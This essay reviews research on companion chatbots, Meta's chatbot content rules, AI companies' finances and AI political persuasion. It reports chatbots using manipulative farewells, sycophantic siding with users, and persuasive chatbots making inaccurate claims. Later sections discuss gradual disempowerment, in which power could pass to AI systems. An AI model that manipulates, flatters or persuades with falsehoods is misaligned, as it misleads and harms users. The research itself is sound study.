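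Curiosity and anger explained much more of why people stayed than enjoyment did, and politeness seems to have played a part. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people wrote back. Three-quarters of those people repeated that they were leaving, and over two-fifths answered politely. A minute or so of extra chat, much of it spent trying to leave, falls short of hijacking. In a further experiment, manipulative farewells made people more inclined to give up the app and speak badly of it, though an app maker that counted only minutes of use might still want them.

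### Meta's rules for its chatbots

In August 2025 Reuters reported on *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, more than 200 pages of Meta's internal rules about what its chatbots could say. The rules permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children but barred describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, according to the Reuters story, which Global News published as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

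Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Andy Stone, its spokesman, told Reuters that the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that the company had removed them. He admitted that Meta had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently. A letter on Senator Markey's website complained that Meta had changed the rules only when Reuters made them public. According to Reuters, Meta removed the passages a little earlier, after the agency's reporters sent questions, but there is no sign that it would have done so otherwise.

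Gordon-Levitt built his September 2025 video for The New York Times around this document. Deseret News reports that he read out some of the replies Meta had considered acceptable, including one to an imaginary eight-year-old, and told viewers he had a child that age. He called what Meta was offering "synthetic intimacy". Stone's public reply addressed Gordon-Levitt's motives and brought up his wife's former seat on OpenAI's board. Press accounts of the reply don't show Stone disputing what Gordon-Levitt had read out.

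The rules were meant to guide employees and contractors as they built and trained the chatbots. A contractor who followed them while judging answers would have had no reason to reject a romantic reply to a child. Meta approved the rules in writing, so it cannot blame this serious failure on a quirk of training. But the rules set out what Meta would tolerate, and Global News notes that they did not necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" answers. Gordon-Levitt went further in Utah, saying that Meta was trying to create this intimacy "to hook young users". Meta's dependence on advertising gives it a motive, but the published parts of the document contain no such plan.

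### Do people become attached?

A third of the British adults in Kirk and colleagues' experiment had used AI for companionship, social contact or emotional support in the previous year. They mostly used general assistants such as ChatGPT rather than companion apps, so the distinction between the two matters less to users than to the companies.

In the same experiment, friendliness increased attachment. On 100-point scales, people who talked to the friendly versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended than those who talked to the cold ones, and 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in future. They were also 14 points further towards seeing the chatbot as a friend, although most people still considered it a tool. At the end of the month, 44 per cent of all participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot.

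The researchers were worried because participants grew sadder about parting from the chatbot over the month while feeling less understood by it. Attachment alone can be healthy, as people also miss good friends. The researchers classed 23 per cent of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern that also occurs in addiction. They estimated that, compared with cold versions, friendly versions produced one additional case of this pattern for every 23 people, and one for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional matters. These cases are trends in how people rated their feelings over four weeks, not diagnoses. The friendly versions had no measurable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or general wellbeing.

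Attachment was strongest at a moderately friendly setting, slightly friendlier than the typical model released in 2025, and weaker at the friendliest setting. A company that kept making its chatbot more affectionate would eventually start to put people off.

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran another four-week trial, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, by text, with a neutral voice or with a more expressive, emotionally engaging voice. They also randomly assigned participants to discuss personal subjects, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. Each participant received $100, according to a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

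People who used the engaging voice ended up slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than those who typed, by 0.11 on the researchers' measure. If emotional engagement breeds dependence, they should have become the most dependent. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones (0.03), but also less dependent (0.06). How lonely or dependent people were at the start mattered much more than the voice or the type of conversation.

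However, the comparison between voices adjusts for the time people spent with the chatbot, and they spent more time with the engaging voice (6.2 minutes a day) than with text (4.4 minutes). If an engaging voice does harm by keeping people talking, this adjustment hides some of that harm.

Fang and colleagues also found that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day finished the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. The press has often reported this as the main finding, but it is a correlation. The researchers did not choose who would use the chatbot heavily, and some people may have talked to it more because their month was going badly. Everybody in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial also cannot show whether they would have been better off without one. Four of the paper's eleven authors worked for OpenAI,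 though the results were unflattering to the company.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a smaller trial that did include people who used no chatbot. The 183 participants either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks later, the researchers found that the word games had been more habit-forming. Few people worry about word games, so forming a habit is not the same as becoming addicted.

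In the longest follow-up so far, *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 people who had chosen to use the companion app Character.AI, and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. About a quarter of the 439 had stopped using it. People who had used it intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and to use it more for companionship and confide in it more. Those who were more involved with chatbots a year later spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing.

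This is the pattern Gordon-Levitt fears, but it is weak. The link between intensive use and time with other people was −0.17, on a scale where 1 would be a perfect match, and the link between time with others and wellbeing was about 0.14. Multiplying the two gives the part of the effect on wellbeing that comes from spending less time with others, about −0.02. Zhang and colleagues measured chatbot use and time with other people in the same follow-up survey, so they cannot tell whether chatbot use reduced time with friends or made up for a lack of it. Nearly two-thirds of the original users did not answer the follow-up, and they may have fared differently.

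There is also evidence of benefit, some of it from De Freitas, who exposed the manipulative farewells. He led *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), in which people talked to a companion every day for a week. They felt less lonely after each session than before it, and on four of the seven days they were clearly less lonely than a group without a chatbot. The sessions also helped more than they expected. However, loneliness fell over the week in the group without a chatbot too, perhaps because the daily check-ins comforted people.

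For a few people the benefit may be much greater. Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika and reported in 2024 that 3 per cent credited it with stopping suicidal thoughts, though a survey can't establish what those students would have done without it. Parents have also sued chatbot companies over the suicides of children who had confided in the chatbots. Averages over hundreds of mostly healthy adults are weak evidence about either group.

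### Is empathy declining?

Gordon-Levitt's claim about empathy has much weaker support than his claim about training. Psychologists usually measure empathy with questionnaires that ask people how much they agree with statements about, for example, feeling concern for less fortunate people or trying to see a friend's side of an argument. In 2011 Sara Konrath and colleagues combined surveys of almost 14,000 American college students between 1979 and 2009 and found that both concern for others and the habit of seeing things from their perspective had fallen, especially after 2000. The finding became famous and is probably the source of much of the talk of an empathy crisis.

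Konrath and colleagues later extended the figures to 2018, in *Empathy Trends in American Youth Between 1979 and 2018*, and found that both measures had been rising again since about 2008. Smartphones and social media spread during that recovery, which makes it harder to blame screens for a decline. Students may have changed how they describe themselves more than how they behave, but that could also be true of the earlier fall. Because the data end before today's chatbots existed, they can't show whether empathy has dropped since 2018 or whether AI contributed.

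An experiment on quarrels comes closest to testing the mechanism. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 leading models took the user's side. When people asked for advice, the models endorsed their actions or plans 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of them.

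They then asked 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot. Half got a sycophantic chatbot, which endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and half got one that did not flatter them. Afterwards, the first group rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the second group did, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends, a drop of about 10 per cent. They still rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers higher, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. If companies train chatbots on such ratings, the chatbots will become more sycophantic.

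Two further experiments found larger effects when 1,605 people imagined themselves in somebody else's dispute and read a reply about it. The researchers also varied the tone of some replies, and warm, human-sounding ones did no more harm than neutral ones with the same message. Gordon-Levitt worries about chatbots that befriend people, but on this evidence a friendly chatbot is harmless in a quarrel as long as it is willing to disagree. However, Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be friendly tends to make them agree more.

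The experiment measured what people intended to do immediately after one conversation, not whether they later apologised. Willingness to apologise is also not the same as empathy, since a person may feel deeply for a sister and still think she was wrong. An earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported a more direct connection to empathy. The sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or address their perspective on the dispute. Taking another person's perspective is part of empathy, and a chatbot that never prompts it could plausibly let the habit weaken over the years.

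The comparison was between two chatbots, so part of the difference may have come from the frank one making people readier to apologise than they would have been on their own. A chatbot that asked how the sister felt might therefore do some good, if people kept using it after it disagreed with them.

All these experiments were on adults, but Gordon-Levitt is most worried about children. Drawing on conversations with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, he argued at the Fortune conference that contact with people helps form a child's brain and that a chatbot offers only a fake version of that contact. A child who is still learning how friendship works is plausibly more vulnerable than a 40-year-old. But chatbots that can hold a convincing conversation are only a few years old, so nobody could yet have followed children who grew up with them into adulthood.

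Many children are already exposed. Zhang and colleagues cite a national survey in which roughly three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion, more than half of them at least a few times a month. Cheng and colleagues cite another in which nearly a third talked to AI instead of people about serious matters. A parent or legislator can reasonably act before the long-term evidence arrives, as people do with new medicines for children. Gordon-Levitt's warning would be easier to defend if he called the loss of empathy a risk rather than a decline already under way.

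### The companion laws

American states have begun to regulate companion chatbots. New York's law took effect in November 2025. It covers systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about the user's feelings and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. Operators must have a procedure for recognising signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and directing people to crisis services. They must also tell users that the chatbot is not human, at the start and at least every three hours in a long conversation. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

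California's Senate Bill 243, which came into force in January 2026, requires companies to have a procedure for suicidal users and to give clear notice that a chatbot is an AI wherever a reasonable person might mistake it for a human. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the child to take a break every three hours and take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexual images or suggesting that the child do something sexual. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, so it may cover a general assistant that can sustain a relationship, even if the company doesn't advertise it as a friend.

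The provisions on suicide and sexual content address the worst cases, including conversations like those in Meta's rules. The reminders look much less useful. Cheng and colleagues told some people that a flattering reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person, and the reply swayed both groups about equally. Three hours is also a very long conversation. The heaviest user in the trial by Fang and colleagues averaged 28 minutes a day, although some people who choose to use companion apps no doubt talk for far longer.

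Neither law controls what companies reward in training. An early draft of the California bill would have required operators to stop companion chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, and from encouraging people to use them more. Legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, because he thought it might amount to a complete ban for minors. In November 2025, Character.AI went further than the law required and stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

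A law against training chatbots to win affection would be hard to write, because preference training also makes them polite, clear and useful, and regulators could not easily say how much warmth is too much. It would be easier to ban particular behaviours, such as putting emotional pressure on users at the end of a conversation. An inspector could test for this as De Freitas and colleagues did, by saying goodbye to each app 200 times and counting the replies that tried to keep the user from leaving.

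## Are AI companies betting on taking over the whole economy?

Gordon-Levitt thinks the biggest AI companies are after much more than a few extra subscriptions to companion apps. In the October video, as quoted by TheWrap, he said they are "betting on the notion that they're going to take over the entire economy", and that this "would be totalitarianism". The companies' public statements and contracts are good evidence of their aims. Whether success would lead to totalitarianism is harder to judge, because no country has ever had an economy that could do without most people's work.

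### What the companies say they want

OpenAI openly aims to build artificial general intelligence, which its charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A company that built such systems would own a substitute for most workers. OpenAI also promises in the charter to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power".

OpenAI's chief executive has described a danger much like the one Gordon-Levitt fears. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that power could end up with "a small handful of companies using and controlling superintelligence" or with people in general, and that OpenAI much prefers the second outcome. He proposes to spread power by giving as many people as possible access to AI, which OpenAI also has a commercial reason to want because it sells subscriptions.

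*Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Korea Times, describes the company's plans as a "massive bet" that AI will change the world economy more profoundly than industrialisation, electricity and the internet. Gordon-Levitt also called them a bet. Anthropic told investors that knowledge workers, roughly people who work with information, did work worth more than $40 trillion in 2025. That is about a third of world output. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had estimated its own potential market at $28.5 trillion earlier in 2026.

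Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity* explains that companies cite huge potential markets like these to persuade investors that they have plenty of room to grow, and don't expect to capture all of them. Anthropic also wrote that its "near-term opportunity" was to make knowledge workers more productive, which is different from replacing them, though this leaves the longer term open.

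Even if AI did all that work, AI companies might not collect most of the money. Suppose AI did the whole $40 trillion of knowledge work for a fiftieth of what people now cost. AI companies would take in $800 billion a year, well under 1 per cent of world output, and employers and their customers would save the other $39 trillion. But a company with no competitors could charge nine-tenths of what people cost and collect $36 trillion. How much of the economy AI companies could take over therefore depends on competition as well as on what AI can do, though the people who used to do the work would lose their pay in either case.

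### The size of the bet

Anthropic and OpenAI are still tiny beside the world economy. Their combined revenue is running at about $118 billion a year, a little under 0.1 per cent of the roughly $126.3 trillion that the International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) forecasts for world output in 2026. Even that overstates their share, because output includes only the value a company adds to what it buys, and both companies pay a lot of their revenue to suppliers of computing power.

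A small share can grow quickly. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 12 times what it had been a year earlier. It grew by 144 per cent in the second quarter and 47 per cent in the third. If it kept growing by 47 per cent a quarter, Anthropic would bring in about $200 billion over the next four quarters, according to Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026). But at that rate its revenue would exceed the output of the world in about five years, so growth has to slow further at some point. OpenAI's revenue hardly changed in October and November and was nearly 20 per cent below what the company had expected for the quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

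The companies' contracts are better evidence of what they expect. In its November filing, Anthropic disclosed commitments to spend $895.4 billion, almost all of it on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within 12 months (Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*). The contracts run as late as 2045 (Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*, 2026). OpenAI has committed to spend about $750 billion on computing by the end of the decade.

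The revenue needed to pay for this depends on how soon the bills are due. If Anthropic's remaining $825 billion fell due evenly over 18 years, it would owe about $46 billion a year, which is less than its current revenue. If the same amount fell due evenly over five years, it would owe $165 billion a year. Computing and infrastructure made up 58 per cent of Anthropic's operating costs in 2025. If that proportion held, the five-year schedule would require about $285 billion a year in revenue to break even, four times what Anthropic has now.

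OpenAI's $750 billion, spread over four years, comes to nearly $190 billion a year. With the same proportion of costs, OpenAI would need about $325 billion in annual revenue, more than six times its present level. On these rather demanding assumptions, the two companies together would have to take in about $610 billion a year by around 2030. That would be 0.4 per cent of the IMF's projection of world output for 2031, and less than Walmart sells in a year.

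Shareholders are hoping for more than that. Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion when its shares began trading in November, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). If investors eventually valued it at 25 times its annual profit, a fairly ordinary ratio for a large, successful company, it would have to earn $80 billion a year to justify that price. In the third quarter it made an operating loss of $567 million.

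"Betting" is a fair word for this. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) puts Anthropic's cash and short-term investments at about $132 billion at the end of September. Anthropic's share sale and a private placement have since raised about $107 billion more. Together, these funds would cover about a quarter of its commitments, and customers or lenders will have to supply the rest. The investment firm Blackstone expects rating agencies to class Anthropic's debt just below investment grade. Altman admits it looks "weird" for OpenAI to buy huge amounts of computing power while its revenue is "relatively small".

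Gordon-Levitt is right about the technical ambition, at least at OpenAI, which says it wants to build systems that can do most paid work better than people. He exaggerates the financial bet. The contracts make sense if Anthropic and OpenAI become two of the largest companies in the world, which would not require taking over anything close to the entire economy.

### How much paid work can AI do?

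Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to measure how much paid freelance work AI can do. They gave AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) real projects that clients had paid freelancers to complete, and counted how often the agent's work was at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its newest public model and about 21 per cent for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

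This is very fast progress, but it doesn't mean AI can do 41 per cent of all paid work. The index covers only work that people can do remotely, so it leaves out nurses, plumbers and cooks. Freelance projects also come with instructions and a defined end product, while office workers spend much of the week finding out what needs doing and dealing with colleagues. A client who gave every project to Claude Fable 5.2 would get work below the professional's standard nearly six times in ten, and would need someone who could identify the substandard work.

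For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. None met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

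An average of 82 per cent means that somebody still has to find and fix the remaining fifth of a report before an employer can publish it. The models' preference for their own work suggests that they would be poor at doing this themselves. On this evidence, AI can take over many separate tasks but can't yet replace a good researcher. However, the jump on the Remote Labor Index took only 13 months, so anyone planning for the next decade would be unwise to assume that this will remain true.

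If AI were already displacing workers on a large scale, their share of national income would probably fall, and in the United States it has. Pay and benefits came to 49.6 per cent of national income in the third quarter of 2026, according to the International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026). The share for the whole year is on course to be below half for the first time since records began in 1929.

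That figure cannot show that AI caused the fall. The share had been slowly falling for decades before ChatGPT appeared. The half that doesn't go to employees also includes some taxes and the cost of equipment wearing out, so it is not all profit. Labour's share can therefore fall when a country fills its data centres with expensive, short-lived chips, even if no workers are replaced.

If AI were doing many people's jobs, companies would also be producing much more per hour worked. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour had risen by 2.1 per cent in a year, at the low end of its range over the past two years. Anthropic and OpenAI are not collecting the money that workers have lost. One per cent of American income is about $300 billion, more than twice the two companies' combined revenue. But an employer that used AI to cut its wage bill would keep most of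 the savings, so the two companies' small revenue doesn't rule out AI as a cause of the loss.

### Would it be totalitarianism?

The political scientists Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski gave the best-known definition of totalitarianism in *Totalitarian Dictatorship and Autocracy* (1956). They listed six features: an official ideology, a single mass party, a police force that rules by terror, a near-monopoly of mass communication, a near-monopoly of weapons, and central direction of the economy.

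A few companies that dominated the economy would have something like the last of these. They might also have a lot of influence over communication if most people got their news and advice from chatbots. But economic dominance alone would not meet this definition, because the companies would have no ruling party, secret police or army, and a government that still had courts and soldiers could break them up.

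Gordon-Levitt could reply that a powerful enough company would acquire whatever powers of government it lacked. The East India Company began as a trading business and ended up governing much of India, with its own army and the right to collect taxes. But it gained that power through conquest and with a charter from the British crown. An AI company would likewise need a government to cooperate or give way before it could rule anyone. The more realistic danger may be an alliance in which the state supplies force and the companies supply surveillance and labour that never refuses an order.

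Gordon-Levitt's comparison of internet users to serfs describes his worry better. He also made it at the Utah AI conference in December 2025, where, according to KSL, he called for "sort of a revolution online", like the American Revolution. He was talking about who owns data, not the whole economy, but feudalism is a closer match for private economic power. A lord controlled people largely by controlling the land they lived on, and he didn't need a mass party or a modern kind of official ideology.

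But the comparison leaves out that serfs had some power because their lords needed them. When the Black Death killed roughly a third to a half of England's people in the 14th century, labour became scarce and the survivors could demand better terms, despite laws meant to hold wages down. People whose work nobody needed would not have that leverage.

### Why losing work could mean losing power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this point to the whole of society. People can influence economies and governments deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but they also have influence simply because economies and governments cannot work without them. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook how much this dependence protects them, because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

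In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. Workers have received around 60 per cent of output for over a century, on a broader measure of labour's share than the one that recently fell below half. Companies mostly make things that ordinary people want because ordinary people have money, and they have money mainly because employers need their work. If AI did the work more cheaply, workers would lose their wages and businesses would increasingly serve whoever still had money.

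The same could happen to governments. A state funded by taxes on its people's work has a reason to educate them and keep them healthy, but it would have much less reason if its taxes came from AI profits. Rulers also have to consider that soldiers and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, a constraint that automated forces would remove. Kulveit and colleagues think citizens could eventually end up in "a novel form of totalitarian system". Gordon-Levitt uses nearly the same word about a company, but they are describing a state that no longer needs its people.

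They also disagree with him about who would be to blame. In their account, a takeover could happen without anyone planning it, even if every AI company behaved well. A business that insists on human supervision loses customers to one that doesn't, and a country that relies on human soldiers and officials falls behind its rivals. As workers see machines catching up, they have less reason to spend years learning a skill, which makes employers turn to machines sooner. Power might even pass to the AI systems that make the decisions rather than to the people who own them.

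In the milder outcome, people live comfortably on investments or government payments as the economy grows, but they have little say in how it develops. In the worse one, AI companies' demand for land and energy pushes up prices until people struggle to afford necessities, even in a very rich economy.

*The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series, reaches a similar conclusion by analogy with the "resource curse". Some countries with a lot of oil or minerals neglect their people because the government gets its money from those resources rather than from taxes on work. The essays predict that AI will have the same effect on governments and companies everywhere. Companies would first stop hiring junior staff, then lay off increasingly senior employees. Eventually the powerful would have no reason to invest in ordinary people, who would have no way to rise.

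The comparison with oil gives the argument only limited support. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected to *The Intelligence Curse* that Norway, which managed its oil well, and Congo, which managed its minerals badly, differ in too many ways to show what caused their different outcomes. The commenter also found it implausible that AI would become good enough to do every job and then stop improving before it became dangerous in other ways, with a handful of owners still safely in control. This second objection offers little comfort, because it implies a world that perhaps nobody can control.

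*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they also assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose their power. That is far from certain, because AI companies need investors, customers and places to build data centres, and people who are losing their jobs can still vote. The Korea Times suggests that hostility to data centres helped the Democrats to a large victory in the American midterm elections of November 2026. AI companies also spend money on politics, but the result suggests that voters would resist losing power over decades.

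### Competition, slow adoption and taxes

Competition is the most obvious obstacle to a takeover by a few companies. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter amid pressure from OpenAI and from cheaper models, many of them Chinese. Anthropic is also far from able to dictate terms to the economy, since nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue came from two customers and it warned investors that many of its largest clients could cut their spending or leave.

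Chinese developers also release the weights of their best models, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run them. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees complained that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*). A developer can't raise the price of a model that a customer has already downloaded. The best open models are only some months behind the leading ones, which limits how much any company can charge for abilities that were new a year ago.

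However, the competing companies have financial ties to one another. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic has committed about $121 billion to Google and up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX's AI unit, both of which develop rival models. Google also bought shares in Anthropic's private placement, as did Microsoft, a long-standing partner of OpenAI. If one AI company loses customers to another, some of the same suppliers and shareholders may still profit. People running open models also need chips, and they often rent them from the same few firms.

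Competition is a good answer to Gordon-Levitt, because cheap AI from a dozen rival companies would stop any one of them from collecting $36 trillion a year. It is a poor answer to Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument depends on competition. Cheap AI would make human workers look expensive sooner, and an illustrator who loses her job is no better off if the model that replaces her is free.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI will transform society and that its abilities will keep improving quickly. But they argue that its effects will come more slowly than the technology allows, because they depend on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. The difference between AI's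 mathematical proofs and its results at Epoch AI fits that description.

History partly supports them. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around them. AI may spread faster, since it needs no new wiring in the customer's office and Anthropic's sales have grown twelvefold in a year. Slow adoption would give people time to retrain and governments time to act, but it would not protect anyone's job or influence if nobody used the time.

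Governments could use that time to decide how to tax the profits and share them out. Altman himself writes that they may need "new economic models" so that everyone can take part. Kulveit and colleagues object that this would only shift the problem, because people who used to support the government through their taxes would depend on it for their income, which would give it a lot of power over them.

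The objection is weaker if people own something instead of receiving an allowance. Alaska put part of its oil income into a public fund and has paid residents a yearly dividend from it since 1982. Oil has supplied much of the state's revenue for decades, yet Alaskans still elect their government and fiercely defend their dividend. But they live under the US constitution and most have jobs, so their example can't show what would happen to people without wages or an outside power to protect their rights. They also created the fund while the state still needed workers, which is a reason to settle who owns a share of AI before people lose their bargaining power.

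Taxing AI profits would be easiest for the countries where the companies are based. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, has complained of an "immense concentration of tech power and wealth" in a few postal districts, mostly American. GeekWire (2026) reports that researchers and developers across Africa, a continent of more than 1.5 billion people, have fewer than 1,000 of the chips they need to train models on local languages. An African government could tax what its residents spend on AI. But if an American company took over the work of Kenyan call centres for clients in London, Kenya would lose the wages and could tax neither the sales nor the profits.

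## How could AI weaken democracy?

People who lose their bargaining power at work can still vote, as long as elections still function. In the published parts of the October interview, Gordon-Levitt didn't explain how AI would cause the decline of democracy he worries about. He has come closest in the video that Reason criticised, which was about social media. Newer kinds of AI could do damage in other ways. Chatbots could persuade voters, fake recordings could deceive them, AI companies could buy influence over elected politicians, and officials could leave their decisions to machines.

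### Changing voters' minds

Election campaigns normally change very few minds. A realistic estimate is that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). Chatbots seem to be more persuasive. In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues asked people to rate their preference between candidates on a 100-point scale, discuss the election with a chatbot that argued for one side, and then rate the candidates again.

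Two months before the 2024 presidential election, researchers tested chatbots on more than 2,300 Americans (Waldron 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*). A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, about four times the effect of traditional advertisements in the previous two elections. One arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In tests on 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles around their 2025 elections, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate shifted by about 10 points. The largest shift came when 500 people discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs (Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*), presumably because fewer people had made up their minds about psychedelics than about Trump.

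These points measure how much a person supports a candidate, not how they vote. A Trump supporter who moves from 20 to 24 on a scale where 100 means complete support for Harris will still vote for Trump.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, investigated what makes a chatbot persuasive. They had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers then compared opinions after these conversations with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

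Tailoring AI's arguments to each voter's personality and circumstances, which many people fear, added less than half a point on average. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Telling the model to provide a lot of facts and evidence worked better than either, raising the average shift in opinion from 8.3 points to 10.6.

The researchers also trained a reward model, like those companies use in preference training, to predict which of a dozen possible replies would change the user's mind most. Picking replies this way raised the effect of a small, freely available Llama model from about 6 points to 9, which matched a much larger commercial model, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A political group could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without the help of a leading AI company.

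Chatbots became less accurate as they became more persuasive. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. They estimated that a chatbot using every method at once would shift opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. They also estimated that 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent across the experiments.

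The false claims probably didn't make the chatbots more persuasive, since a model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make things up. David Rand, a senior author of both papers, suspects that a chatbot under pressure to supply more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones. In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones.

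Other researchers have found less reason for alarm. Argyle, Busby and colleagues found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg's British team had a similar result on tailoring, but found conversation 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message. The British experiments were very large, so they were better able to detect a difference of that size.

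Research in 2026 has mostly confirmed the main finding. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) cites a test of seven leading models on more than 19,000 people, in which every model outperformed real campaign advertisements. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that AI could also influence behaviour, such as signing petitions and donating money, although the conversations that change people's opinions most are not necessarily the ones that get them to act.

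In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set AI against 56 elite debaters, four of them former world champions. The debaters chose the issues and were paid to prepare for about eight hours, but AI still moved people's opinions 4.6 points further. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write a typical reply of 54 words, while AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Its advantage seems to come from the number of claims it can make, and people were bad at judging those claims. Whether they felt the other side had made things up had almost no connection with the share of claims that were false.

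Most of the effect wears off. About a third of it remained after a month in the American election experiment, and around two-fifths in the British one. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

A campaign would also have to get people to talk to its chatbot, whereas the experiments paid participants to do so. Suppose one in 50 opposing voters chats with it a month before the election. If the chatbot moves each of those voters by 3.9 points and a third of that shift lasts until the election, the average opposing voter would move by 3.9 ÷ 3 ÷ 50, or less than 0.03 points.

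AI companies are in a stronger position because hundreds of millions of people already talk to their products every week, sometimes about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone had equal access to the models. A general assistant that leaned slightly to one side would probably move people less in each conversation than a chatbot designed to persuade them, but it would have many more conversations. Surveys that test single conversations can't show how much such an assistant would change people's views over several years.

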